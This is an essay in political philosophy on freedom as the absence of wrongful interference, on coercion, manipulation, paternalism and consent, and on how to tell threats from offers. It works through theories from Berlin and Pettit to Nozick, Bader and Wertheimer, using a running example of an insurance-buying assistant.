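# Freedom from immoral interference, and how to tell legitimate from wrongful influence on choice

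## Influence, interference and the question of what makes them wrong

Political philosophers disagree about what makes a person unfree. Many hold that she becomes less free whenever other people block her choices, even with good reason. Others hold that she is free as long as nobody interferes with her immorally, however much people shape her conduct by legitimate means. Anyone who takes the second view needs an account of which ways of influencing people are morally acceptable. Doctors, advertisers, legislators and software designers need one too, whatever they think about freedom.

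Influence, in the broadest sense, is anything one agent or system does that changes what another person chooses, believes or wants. The term is morally neutral and covers a friend's advice, a price cut and a death threat. Interference is influence that obstructs a person's choice, either by changing her options or by impairing how she decides. It need not be wrong. For example, police who close the road to a burning building interfere with drivers without wronging them. Immoral interference is interference that wrongs the person subjected to it.

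### One buyer and seven influences

Using one example makes the theories easier to compare. Nadia needs health insurance and chooses it through an online assistant, a program that asks her questions, lists plans and lets her buy one. The assistant's owner earns commission from only one insurer. Each of the seven cases below describes one thing the assistant might do.

- (A) It shows her a relevant true fact that she had missed: the plan she is about to buy does not cover a drug she takes.
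- (B) It preselects the plan that pays the commission. Nadia can pick another with one click.
- (C) It leaves the plan that suits her best off the list. The insurer sells that plan elsewhere, but Nadia has never heard of it.
- (D) It makes cancelling a plan take ten steps, though buying one takes a single step.
- (E) It shows a notice that an offer is about to end. The notice is false.
- (F) It detects that she is anxious and shows her hospital stories that are true but frightening.
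- (G) Over months, what it shows her changes what she wants from insurance. She began by wanting a cheap plan for emergencies, and she now sincerely wants cover for everything.

The technology in case F is plausible. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) recounts a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "anxious" or "stressed". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at them.

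### Liberty and autonomy

Modern discussion of freedom usually starts from a 1958 essay by Isaiah Berlin. Berlin separated negative liberty, the absence of obstacles imposed by other people, from positive liberty, which is control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver who crosses town without meeting a roadblock or diversion and could turn either way at every junction. But she is addicted to cigarettes and is racing to reach the tobacco shop before it closes, though she knows this will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She is free in the negative sense but not in the positive sense, because she cannot control a craving she would rather be rid of.

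Berlin distrusted the positive idea of liberty. Once people identify someone's "true" self with her rational self, he argued, those who claim to know what a rational person would want can force it on her and call the result liberation. John Christman, a later defender of positive liberty, tries to avoid this by asking only whether a person formed her desires through reflection on real alternatives or through pressure, manipulation or ignorance, whatever those desires are. In Nadia's case, a theorist of negative liberty would begin with the plans she can buy, while Christman would ask how she came to prefer one of them.

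Republican theorists, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, hold that a person is unfree when someone has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. They call this domination, and their standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. A republican would care about what the assistant's owner could do to Nadia's list tomorrow, even if the assistant did nothing worse today than show her the fact in case A.

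Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that these camps share one concept. On his analysis, every claim about freedom involves an agent, a constraint the agent is free from, and something the agent is free to do or become. The camps differ over what counts as each of these, and the dispute over immoral interference is mostly about what counts as a constraint.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy, an idea related to freedom, as governing one's life by reasons and motives that are one's own. Freedom generally concerns whether a person can act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are her own. Philosophers tend to require that an autonomous person be competent, which takes some capacity for rational thought and self-control, and that her motives be authentic, which on many accounts means that she could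 reflect on them and endorse them. A person can also lack autonomy in one part of her life and have it elsewhere; an addicted smoker, for example, may govern herself well in everything except smoking.

### Coercion, persuasion, deception and manipulation

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, contrasts two people who want money from a woman named Valerie. Cody tells her, "Your money or your life." This is attempted coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves her no reasonable alternative. Rick, who works for a charity, points out her moral reasons to help people in need. This is attempted rational persuasion, which means giving someone reasons that she can assess for herself. The two attempts are morally very different, but in both cases Valerie knows what the man is doing, and he works through her ability to deliberate, though Cody does so only by presenting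 a consideration he expects to overwhelm everything else.

Philosophers usually treat coercion as a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other considerations can outweigh this. Few think it is never justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that no society seems able to function without some authorised uses of it, such as the state enforcing its laws.

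Deception works differently. A deceiver gets someone to believe something false, and he can do this without impairing her reasoning. In an example Todd adapts from Joel Rudinow, travellers at a fork in the road ask a man the way to Pinsk, and he directs them to Minsk, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. They reason soundly from what he tells them but end up in the wrong city.

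Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. Most writers distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion and regard it as objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists familiar tactics: making someone feel guilty for what she prefers, nagging her, threatening to sulk, exaggerating the merits of one choice, and making her doubt her own judgement. Theorists disagree about what, if anything, unites these tactics, variously pointing to bypassed reason, trickery or pressure. They also disagree about how manipulation relates to deception. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, and they count deception as one form, whereas Todd thinks that the man at the fork deceives the travellers without quite manipulating them.

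Not all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to affect how his companion feels without offering her an argument, but Todd expects that many people would hesitate to say he is trying to manipulate her.

### Paternalism and consent

Paternalism is interfering with someone, or steering her, for what the influencer sees as her own good. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against its forceful version in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that if doing something would make a man happier or wiser, that is a good reason for reasoning with him, persuading him or entreating him, but not for compelling him.

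Mill's rule does not settle how to judge gentler methods. Choice architecture is the way someone presents options, including their order, wording, defaults and the effort each one takes. A nudge is a deliberate change in that architecture that steers people without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) explains why defenders of nudges can call their programme both liberal and paternalistic. It is paternalistic because a substantive view of what people ought to choose guides it, and liberal because it leaves their options alone. Calling it liberal for that reason assumes that freedom depends only on which options are open, so the argument will not satisfy someone who also cares about how people come to choose.

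The owner of Nadia's assistant, who stands to earn a commission, need not be a paternalist. But suppose a health ministry ran the assistant and preselected the same plan because its officials thought it best for her. Her screen would look the same as in case B, but the motive would be different. A theory of wrongful influence has to settle whether that difference matters morally.

Consent is agreement that permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. A patient's consent allows a surgeon to cut her, and Nadia's click on "buy" allows an insurer to charge her. But a signature forced at gunpoint permits nothing. Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation also undermines consent, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree far less on how to tell which influences are manipulative.

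*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, concludes that no amount of information can turn a decision made under hidden influence into consent. On its account, the person believes she acted from her own motives when in fact a device prompted her, so the decision was never truly hers. The paper is right that informing people is not enough, but as a general rule its conclusion would invalidate too many decisions. People are almost always influenced in ways they don't notice when they buy something, and most purchases still seem binding. The rule needs to specify how much hidden influence, and of what sort, makes a decision no longer the person's own.

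### Two routes to a changed choice

One party can influence another's choice by changing her options or by changing how she perceives and weighs them. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this contrast to distinguish coercion from manipulation. Manipulation, he wrote, leaves a person's options unchanged and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

Neither route is suspect in itself. An insurer that cuts its premium changes Nadia's options, and the true fact in case A changes how she sees the plans, but neither wrongs her. Somebody obstructs her choice when they remove or burden an option, or impair the thinking by which she chooses.

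Most of the seven cases are easy to place on one route or the other. The ten steps in case D change how much time and effort it takes her to cancel. The false notice in case E and the hospital stories in case F affect what she believes about the plans or how heavily she weighs certain risks, but leave the plans themselves unchanged. In case B every plan is one click away, so if the preselected box affects her, it does so mainly through how the list is presented to her. Case G acts at an earlier stage, on the wants by which she judges any plan. Case C is harder to place because the best plan is still on sale, so in one sense she has the option, but she can hardly choose a plan she has never heard of.

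A negative view of freedom can take account of what happens inside a person's head, so these routes do not correspond to Berlin's two liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an obstacle can be "external", one concerning where it is and the other where it came from. A phobia of genetic origin is internal in both senses. Brainwashing leaves an obstacle in the victim's mind that other people put there. A theorist who counts only what others do to us can therefore count brainwashing and milder forms of meddling with someone's judgement.

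### Identification and evaluation

Two questions recur throughout this subject, and people often misunderstand each other because they confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question, which is what counts as manipulation, from the evaluation question, which is what manipulation is wrong and why. It poses them about manipulation, but they apply equally to interference.

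Whether an act is coercive is a separate question from whether it is wrong. When a court threatens a man with prison unless he pays what he owes, everyone can agree that it is coercing him and still disagree about whether it should.

The answers still constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence (setting coercion aside), and the man with the cologne acts wrongly. Few people would accept that, so one of the two answers has to change. Some writers concentrate on evaluation. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists reasons why an influence may be unethical, as a guide for people who develop algorithms that could influence users.

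In Case A, the fact is true and relevant to Nadia's decision, and she can check it and decide how much weight to give it. Every plan remains available. This is rational persuasion, which Susser and colleagues regard as almost always acceptable. It obstructs nothing, so it is not interference, and there is nothing to condemn. This verdict depends on the assistant showing her the fact because it is relevant. A program that showed only the true facts that favoured one insurer would need a separate assessment.

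### Why the definition of freedom matters

A definition of freedom is moralised if it contains a moral term such as "wrongful" or "permissible". Under such a definition, we have to answer the evaluation question before we can say whether an influence has made Nadia less free.

Suppose two of her friends argue about the ten steps in case D. One thinks a company may set whatever cancellation procedure it likes, while the other thinks this procedure wrongs her. If freedom depends only on obstacles, they can settle whether the steps make her less free to leave before arguing about whether the company was entitled to impose them. If only wrongful obstacles reduce freedom, they have to agree on whether the company acted wrongly before they can agree on whether she is less free.

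The choice of definition also affects what can serve as a reason against an influence. People often object to an influence because it takes away someone's freedom. With a moralised definition, that objection is circular, because the loss of freedom depends on the influence being wrong and so cannot be what makes it wrong. Something else has to explain the wrong, perhaps a violated right, a lie or a harm. Allen Wood raises a related worry about moralised uses of "coercion" and "manipulation". He thinks moral argument goes better when such words refer to objective facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve.

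A neutral definition also has a drawback, which is that saying someone has lost freedom no longer implies that anybody has wronged her. By that standard, the driver whom the police turn back from the fire is less free, and so is a burglar who finds the door locked.

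## Freedom defined as the absence of wrongful interference

Anyone who wants to say that the driver and the burglar have lost no freedom must put a moral term into the definition of freedom. Gerald MacCallum's three-part analysis, "x is free from y to do or become z", shows where that term could go. In case D, for example, we can ask whether Nadia (x) is free from obstruction by the assistant (y) to leave her plan (z).

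Many theorists of negative liberty hold that a person can be free or unfree to do any action, however wicked, and that any obstacle other people create can make a person unfree. A moralised theory restricts which actions count, which obstacles count, or both.

### Wrongful constraints and permissible actions

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick is the usual example of someone who limits which constraints count as making a person unfree. According to *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen, 2024), he holds that a constraint makes someone unfree only if a libertarian theory of justice cannot justify it. On that theory, people own themselves and whatever they have fairly acquired or received. A farmer who fences her own field therefore doesn't make passing walkers less free, but a stranger who fences her out of it does make her less free.

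Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, narrows z using John Locke's distinction between liberty and licence. A person's liberty covers only what she has a right to do, in the sense that she has no duty not to do it. Everything else is licence, so stopping someone from doing it takes away none of her liberty. Locke went further. He thought that a hedge hardly confines us if it only keeps us away from bogs and precipices, which would exclude things that are bad for us as well as things that are wrong. Bader's version excludes only wrongs, so paternalists can't use it to argue that stopping someone from doing what is merely bad for her leaves her liberty intact.

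Narrowing y to wrongful constraints and narrowing z to permissible actions usually lead to the same verdict, because people who rightfully stop someone are often stopping a wrong. The verdicts differ when someone uses wrongful means to stop a wrongful act. Suppose an unarmed burglar is climbing through a window when a neighbour breaks both his legs with a bat. A shout would have sent the burglar running, so the violence wrongs him. The neighbour has made him unfree to burgle the house if every wrongful constraint counts, but not if only permissible actions count, since the burglar had no right to burgle it. On either view, the neighbour has made him unfree to walk home, which he did have a right to do.

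There is also a reverse case. A woman takes the last parking space in a street just before another driver reaches it. The other driver had every right to park there, but no right that anyone keep the space for her. A theory that narrowed only z would imply that the woman has made her unfree to park, which seems an odd thing to say about ordinary bad luck. Bader avoids this by narrowing y as well. On his definitions:

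- A person is free to do something if she has a right to do it and no constraint that violates her rights prevents her.
- She is unfree to do it if she has a right to do it and such a constraint does prevent her.
- She is "not-free" to do it if she has no right to do it.

The driver who missed the space is therefore still free to park there, but unable to. Nadia might be in the same position in case C. She has a right to buy the plan that the assistant hides. If she also has a right that the assistant show her every suitable plan, hiding it makes her unfree to buy it. Otherwise, she is free to buy it but unable to, because she doesn't know it exists. Bader accepts that freedom and ability are separate on a moralised account, though many people would hesitate to call Nadia free in that situation.

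### Responsibility for an obstacle

David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson propose a weaker moral condition, under which an obstacle makes someone unfree only if another person is morally responsible for it. If a man locks his lodger in the house, she is unfree to leave, but if a snowdrift blocks the door, she is only unable to leave. Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer hold the rival causal view, which requires only that another person's action brought the obstacle about. Miller worried that causation alone might make almost every inability count as unfreedom, since enough people working together could remove almost any obstacle.

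Someone can be responsible for an obstacle without having done wrong by creating it. A prison officer is responsible for a convict's confinement, and the convict is therefore unfree, even if the sentence is just. The company that designed the ten steps in case D is responsible for them whether or not it had the right to impose them. Nadia's two friends could therefore agree that the company had obstructed her but disagree about whether it had wronged her.

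Agreement is harder to reach about omissions. Suppose a neighbour could easily clear the snowdrift and doesn't bother. Kristjánsson and Miller allow that this failure can make the person inside unfree, while Steiner and Kramer deny it. To decide whether the neighbour is responsible, we need some view of what neighbours owe each other. Love (2025), in *The Right to Freedom*, therefore classes the responsibility view as moralised, because it relies on a moral theory from outside the idea of non-interference to determine which obstacles count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent suggestion by Huseynli that the responsibility view may pick out the same obstacles as the causal view if being responsible means only that others may ask you to answer for what you did, without implying blame. The responsibility view would then need much less moral theory, but there would also be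 less reason to prefer it.

### Kant and independence from another's choice

Immanuel Kant held that everyone is born with a single right, the right to freedom, which he described as "independence from being constrained by another's choice" so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Love's reconstruction starts from the human capacity to choose and pursue one's own ends. Respecting that capacity in other people means letting them direct their own wills. Since nobody has a right to direct anyone else's will, everyone can have this freedom in full at the same time.

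Assault shows how this differs from negative liberty. On a neutral view, a law against assault takes some freedom from attackers to give more valuable freedom to their victims. On Love's view, the law takes nothing the attacker had a right to, because his freedom never included control over someone else's body. Drugging a person without her consent violates her freedom by disabling her capacity to choose. Slavery violates it even if the master never gives an order, because it subordinates one person's choices to another's.

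Love and Bader will often agree about particular cases, but they reason in opposite directions. Bader starts with a set of rights and defines liberty by them, while Love starts with the right to independence and derives the other rights from it. She calls the resulting idea of freedom moral but not moralised, since its content doesn't come from a separate theory of rights.

Love argues that basic rights over one's body follow directly from independence, but that independence doesn't determine who owns which field or which side of the road people should drive on. A democratic legislature that represents everyone equally has to decide such things, presumably including the rules for cancelling an insurance plan. If so, a Kantian could not say whether the ten steps violate Nadia's freedom without knowing what the law requires of insurers or what a legislature ought to require of them.

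### Non-domination

The republican Philip Pettit reaches a similar verdict on slavery without starting from a right. He begins with Berlin's argument that if being free meant only that nobody stops you from doing what you want, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Berlin concluded that others must also leave open the options you don't want. Pettit argues that, by the same reasoning, if being free meant only that nobody interferes, a slave could free herself by flattering her master until he left her alone. He finds that just as absurd, and concludes that freedom cannot depend on someone else's goodwill. He therefore counts unchecked power as a loss of freedom even when nobody uses it.

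On this view, interference that a person controls does not reduce her freedom. When the sailors tie Ulysses to the mast on his orders, they prevent him from steering towards the sirens, and a strict liberal would say he has lost the freedom to do so. Pettit says they have not made him unfree, as long as they are bound to follow his instructions. He applies the same reasoning to a government that serves interests its citizens share and could openly avow. Ian Carter, a defender of negative freedom, rejects the comparison because Ulysses asked to be tied up, whereas it is hard to believe that a convict wants to go to prison, even under laws the public controls.

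Liberals also doubt that they need a new concept to explain what is wrong with domination. Someone who must grovel to get her way can do fewer things in combination than someone who needn't, because she can't both keep her self-respect and have what she wants. She is also more likely to suffer interference later. Carter and Kramer think these two facts explain the loss of freedom. Republicans answer that a low probability of interference isn't enough for freedom. If a society lets husbands thwart their wives at will, the wife of a kind man remains in his power, and other people may treat her accordingly, for instance when deciding whether to offer her a job.

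The disagreement affects what we should say about Nadia before the assistant has done anything wrong. If its owner has strong commercial reasons to list every plan fairly, a liberal who counts probabilities will find little loss of freedom. A republican will want to know whether a regulator or the customers could stop the owner from changing the list. (Digital platforms raise this question on a much larger scale.)

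### List and Valentini's map

Christian List and Laura Valentini sort theories of freedom by two questions. The first is whether every interference restricts freedom, or only interference that fails some further test. The second is whether freedom requires only that nobody interferes as things stand, or also that a person would stay free from interference if others came to want something different. They call the more demanding kind of freedom robust.

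| | Not robust: nobody interferes as things stand | Robust: others also lack the power to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| **Not moralised: all interference counts** | Liberal non-interference | Freedom as independence |
| **Moralised: only some interference counts** | Nozick's view | Republican non-domination |

Pettit would object to his place in the bottom row. He means his definition to be descriptive, and he now writes of "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary" interference, partly because "arbitrary" sounds like a moral criticism. Whether someone controls what others do to her looks like a question of fact. But critics suspect that republicans still rely on moral judgement when they deny that parents dominate their children, since parents plainly have much power that their children don't control.

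List and Valentini favour freedom as independence, which is robust but not moralised. Love points out that, despite the name, it differs from Kant's ideal, which is moral from the start. List and Valentini want a theory of freedom to pick out the constraints that need justifying and to fit ordinary speech. On Pettit's view, a prisoner serving a sentence under a law that citizens control is not unfree, yet she can demand a justification for being locked up, and most people would call her unfree. On the liberal view, a slave whose master lets her take a nap is free to nap, yet she too can demand a justification for her subjection to him. Freedom as independence counts both the prisoner and the slave as unfree, as List and Valentini want, because it treats every interference, and even the mere power to interfere, as a constraint on freedom.

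Carter and Shnayderman object in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (2019) that independence leaves nobody free. They argue that if the bare possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere, however unlikely the constraint may be. Moen's explanation is that a person's freedom becomes more robust only when something restrains those who might interfere with her. An electric fence protects a landowner by keeping others out, and the threat of prison protects pedestrians by restraining would-be attackers. Republicans can say that such protective interference makes nobody unfree. List and Valentini count all interference as a source of unfreedom, so on their theory each gain in protection for one person makes somebody else less free.

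List and Valentini try to soften the requirement by counting only interference that would be easy to carry out and by allowing degrees of independence. Moen replies that interference stays easy until somebody restrains the people who might attempt it, so the same difficulty arises at every degree. He considers weighing protection from interference against the number of actions people can perform, but thinks this would measure the same thing as the liberal theory. This seems right, and it leaves little reason to treat independence as a separate ideal. But List and Valentini's observation about the prisoner doesn't depend on that ideal, and it remains a problem for anyone who moralises freedom.

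Non-domination faces a milder form of the objection. Anyone could be stabbed in the street, so republicans require only that nobody could do it with impunity. Some attackers will always escape punishment, and Pettit concedes that he cannot say exactly how reliable the law has to be. Moen concludes that republican freedom may well be possible, but that its definition is too vague for us to be sure.

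### The prisoner

Bader argues for moralising freedom from the premise that making someone unfree always wrongs her. Stopping a person from doing what he has no right to do doesn't in itself wrong him, although the means may, as they did when the vigilante used his bat. An obstacle that violates nobody's rights doesn't wrong anyone either. Bader concludes that neither makes anyone unfree.

The prisoner objection challenges the premise that making someone unfree always wrongs her. Zwolinski (2013), in *Against Moralized Freedom*, imagines a justly convicted criminal whom armed guards keep in a cell. Nobody is violating his rights, so the moralised view seems to imply that he is free, which hardly anyone would say. Zwolinski grants that a clash with ordinary speech doesn't refute a definition, since people use the word "free" in several incompatible ways, but he thinks such a clash invites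 confusion.

Bader's *Moralizing Liberty* (2018) rejects the objection, and his three-way classification supplies an answer to it. The prisoner has no right to walk out, so he is "not-free" to leave, just as he is not-free to rob a bank. Pettit similarly calls convicts "non-free" but not "unfree". This answer is available only to a theorist who restricts which actions count toward freedom. One who restricted only which constraints count would have to admit that no relevant constraint stops the prisoner from leaving.

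The answer rebuts the charge that Bader must call the prisoner free, but it ignores how the walls restrict him. If he escapes to the seaside, he still has no right to be there, so he is as "not-free" to walk along the beach as he was in prison, yet he has obviously gained some sort of freedom. Or suppose that the man in the next cell is innocent. In ordinary speech both men are unfree because both are locked in. On Bader's account only the innocent man is unfree to leave, and we can't tell which of them that is until we know who committed the crime. A moralised definition can still be useful, but only as a technical definition of a kind of freedom that matters in a particular way. Love treats Kantian freedom like this, as one sense of freedom among many.

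The other premises are harder to reject. If the state can give a justly convicted prisoner a good justification, it hasn't wronged him, though List and Valentini are right that even he can ask for one. Their case does show that we often want a word for interference that calls for justification, whether or not anyone can provide it, and most people use "unfreedom" for this.

### Rights and circular arguments

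Even if a moralised definition of freedom is acceptable, it may be of little use. G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Nozick, argued that libertarians justify rights by appealing to freedom while defining freedom by those same rights. Zwolinski, himself a libertarian, makes the same complaint about other libertarians. People often like private property because it protects them from interference. A woman who owns her house, for example, needs no planner's permission to paint the bedroom. But if freedom means only that nobody interferes with what she has a right to do, we must already know that the house is rightfully hers before we can say that a planner who stopped her would take away her freedom.

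In his best-known argument, Nozick asks his opponents to imagine that wealth is distributed in whatever way they consider just. Many people then choose to pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, and by the end of the season he is far richer than anyone else. To restore the original pattern, the state would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money. Nozick concludes that liberty conflicts with any theory of justice that requires wealth to follow a pattern, such as equality.

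Cohen replies that enforcing property rights interferes with people too. If other people own all the land, someone who owns none needs their permission to stand anywhere, and they may remove her by force if she stays without it. On a neutral definition, then, every system of property makes somebody less free. Nozick can claim that his own system doesn't, but only by saying that those who own nothing had no right to use the land. Egalitarians can likewise say that nobody has a right to make payments that upset the equal pattern, so blocking those payments takes away no liberty. Bader accepts this, although he defends moralised liberty. If justice is part of the definition, liberty is compatible with every theory of justice and can't help anyone choose between them.

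One solution is to ground rights in something other than freedom. Some libertarians start from each person's ownership of herself and treat liberty as non-interference with property. Zwolinski thinks this view is consistent but puts property ahead of liberty, whereas he values property because it protects people from being controlled by others. If private property turned out to force workers into jobs where employers dictated their bathroom breaks and what they could say about politics in their own time, he would count that against private property as a threat to liberty. A libertarian who defined liberty by property rights could not make that objection unless the employers had violated a right. Bader accepts a more modest role for freedom, which he thinks can't justify rights at the most basic level but is still useful for classifying what people do to one another.

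Another way out is to define interference by a feature we can recognise without a moral theory. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, identifies licence with acts that "proactively impose" on other people, and defends private property on the ground that it minimises such acts. But it is hard to say who imposes on whom. When a walker crosses a field and the farmer throws her out, each has done something to the other, and we may blame the walker only because we already think of the field as the farmer's. The same difficulty arises with threats, where we need a baseline to say whether a proposal makes someone worse off.

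Zwolinski uses a simpler definition in *Conceptual Claims Aren't Moral Claims* (2013), where freedom is the absence of interference by others. He accepts that property restricts freedom in some ways and protects it in others. This definition avoids the circularity, but Love doubts that such a bare definition can explain why freedom matters. A patient who agrees to the only promising treatment makes an important free choice, though she has few options. A slave would still seem thoroughly unfree even if she had more options than she would have had outside slavery. Love presents this as a dilemma for theorists. If they add moral conditions to fit our intuitions, they can no longer use freedom as a foundation for rights, but if they leave those conditions out, their definition no longer captures the intuitions that made freedom seem worth protecting.

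Her own Kantian solution is to treat freedom as a status that others must respect. The argument isn't circular, because the right to independence doesn't presuppose the rights that follow from it. But it depends on the premise that each person has authority over her own choices and nobody else's, and Love acknowledges that anyone who uses this idea of freedom must accept some Kantian commitments. The solution is also little help with particular cases until somebody works out what falls under each person's authority. Nobody doubts that Nadia's body falls under hers, but her friends were arguing about whether a quick exit from an insurance contract does.

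### Freedom as a good and freedom as a claim

Bader separates two reasons for valuing freedom, which partly explain the argument over definitions. One is that freedom is a good, and it is better to have more of it. On this approach, being free to do something matters because doing it would be worthwhile. People therefore need money and ability as well as non-interference, and a government can ask which policies give its citizens the most valuable opportunities. Nadia loses a lot in case C, since the hidden plan is the one that suits her best. A new insurer that offered her an even better plan would add to her freedom.

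The other reason is that freedom is a claim on how others treat us. So interfering with someone's liberty is wrong in itself, even if the lost option was worth little or she couldn't have used it. In one of Bader's examples, a man who can't walk owns some land, and someone wrongfully builds an obstacle that would stop him from walking on it even if he could. The obstacle takes away nothing he could have done, but on Bader's view the builder has made him unfree to walk on his own land. Similarly, Nadia might be so happy with her plan that she never tries to cancel it. The ten steps would then not keep her from anything she wants, but if she has a right to cancel easily, the company still violates it.

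These reasons conflict when interfering with one person would protect the freedom of several others. Someone who wants to maximize freedom has a reason to lock up one innocent man if this would stop a gang from locking up five. But someone who regards freedom as a claim will say that the man's claim rules this out, even though more people will end up locked up.

A moralised definition suits the idea of freedom as a claim on others. Nobody has to respect another person's opportunity to commit murder, so anyone who thinks of freedom as something to respect must separate the opportunities that deserve respect from those that don't. A neutral definition suits the idea of freedom as a good, since even a wrongful opportunity can benefit the person who has it. But neither pairing is required. We could hold that people owe each other a justification for obstructing any choice, which would make freedom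 a claim on others while keeping its definition neutral. On that view, the ten steps make Nadia less free to leave, and the company owes her a justification for them. Her friends can agree on both points and still disagree about whether the company's justification is good enough.

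## Interference with options: threats, obstacles and hidden alternatives

In case D, the company changes Nadia's options by making one of them take more effort. People also change each other's options by attaching consequences to them. A robber makes it dangerous to keep a wallet, and an employer makes it profitable to turn up for work. Each makes a conditional proposal of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Most philosophers call the robber's proposal a threat and the employer's an offer, and think that only threats can coerce. Since both proposals have the same form, something else must distinguish threats from offers.

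### Threats, offers and baselines

Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" shaped most later work on the subject. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his analysis, one person coerces another if he wants to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her he will make doing it less attractive than refraining, and she refrains partly for that reason. A robber whose victim ignores the threat and walks away has only attempted coercion. Guards who drag a man to his cell don't coerce him in this sense, because they act on his body rather than his choice. Scott Anderson thinks this analysis is too narrow, since police and prison officers use force and threats together for a single purpose.

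You can't tell whether a proposal is a threat from its wording alone. A robber might say "your money or your life", but so might a company selling the only drug that can save a patient. The usual test is whether the outcome the recipient likes less is worse for her than a baseline, which is how things would stand without the proposal. A robber threatens a passer-by because he will hurt her if she refuses, whereas normally she could keep her purse and come to no harm. A travel agent only makes an offer, because a customer who refuses gets no holiday, but nobody was going to give her a free one.

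Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", combine a threat with an offer. Suppose an insurer tells Nadia that it will cut her premium if she renews today and double it if she doesn't. If the baseline is her current premium, the proposal counts as a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off.

But the current premium may be the wrong baseline. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that if we compare a seller's proposal with what he usually does, every shopkeeper who raises his prices is threatening his customers. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, suggests comparing it instead with what the customer could do for herself if the seller had proposed nothing. If she could get a better price elsewhere, the new price is merely unattractive. Whether the insurer is threatening Nadia would then depend on how easily she could buy similar cover from someone else.

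### The slave case

Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. This proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, since the slave can now avoid a beating, but it is a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do, which is never to beat him. Most people would say that a slave who performs the task to escape the beating does so under a threat.

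Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather live in a world where nobody beats him, so the moral baseline applies. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. We may suppose that the dealer morally ought to supply no drugs at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the baseline, and the dealer is threatening him.

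Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if those preferences were always decisive, much of ordinary business would be coercive. An employer who warned idle workers that he would fire them would be coercing them, because most workers would like to be paid without working.

Zimmerman keeps the normal course of events as the baseline and concedes that the slave owner is making an offer. He calls it a coercive offer because the owner actively prevents the slave from being free, a feasible situation that the slave would much prefer. To show why prevention matters, he describes two factory owners on an island, both with terrible jobs to fill. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and plans to offer him work the next day. The second had no part in the kidnapping, but he finds the man first and makes the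 same sort of offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the castaway but only the kidnapper's offer coerces him. Likewise, a seller who charges a sick customer an outrageous price for penicillin coerces her if he has cornered the market, but merely exploits her if an accident destroyed everyone else's stock.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this disagreement may be largely verbal, since the castaway is coerced by the kidnapping rather than by the job offer. Zimmerman's condition is useful whatever we call the offer, because it makes us ask how someone came to have such poor options and who is stopping her from getting better ones.

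### Wertheimer's moralised theory

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory of coercion, the most influential of the moralised theories, uses the moral baseline. A proposal must pass two tests to count as coercive. First, the person making it must indicate that, if the recipient refuses, he will leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer thinks that this second test also requires moral judgement. A man may reasonably damage a car if someone threatens to cut off his arm unless he does, but he may not reasonably kill a neighbour to stop someone from trampling his flowers.

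The first test explains a contrast between two employers in Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One says "sleep with me or I will fire you", and the other says "do your job or I will fire you". Both threaten dismissal, but only the first seems to coerce. Blackmail is harder for Wertheimer to explain, because a man who threatens to report someone's crime unless she joins a medical trial has every right to report it. Some theorists with moralised accounts therefore add that a proposal can be illegitimate because the threat is improperly linked to the demand.

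Some rightful threats also seem coercive. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot appears to coerce him, just as a robber would. Zimmerman borrows another counterexample from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing, and his demand may be just, but he is still using its dependence on him to force a change. Zimmerman also thinks that moral baselines give the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad, a complaint related to the circularity objection. On a moral baseline, the wrong lies in breaching a duty the coercer already had, such as the slave owner's duty not to beat anyone. Zimmerman thinks coercion is wrong because it forces someone into a situation she strongly wants to avoid, or because it uses her preferences as a mere tool for someone else's ends.

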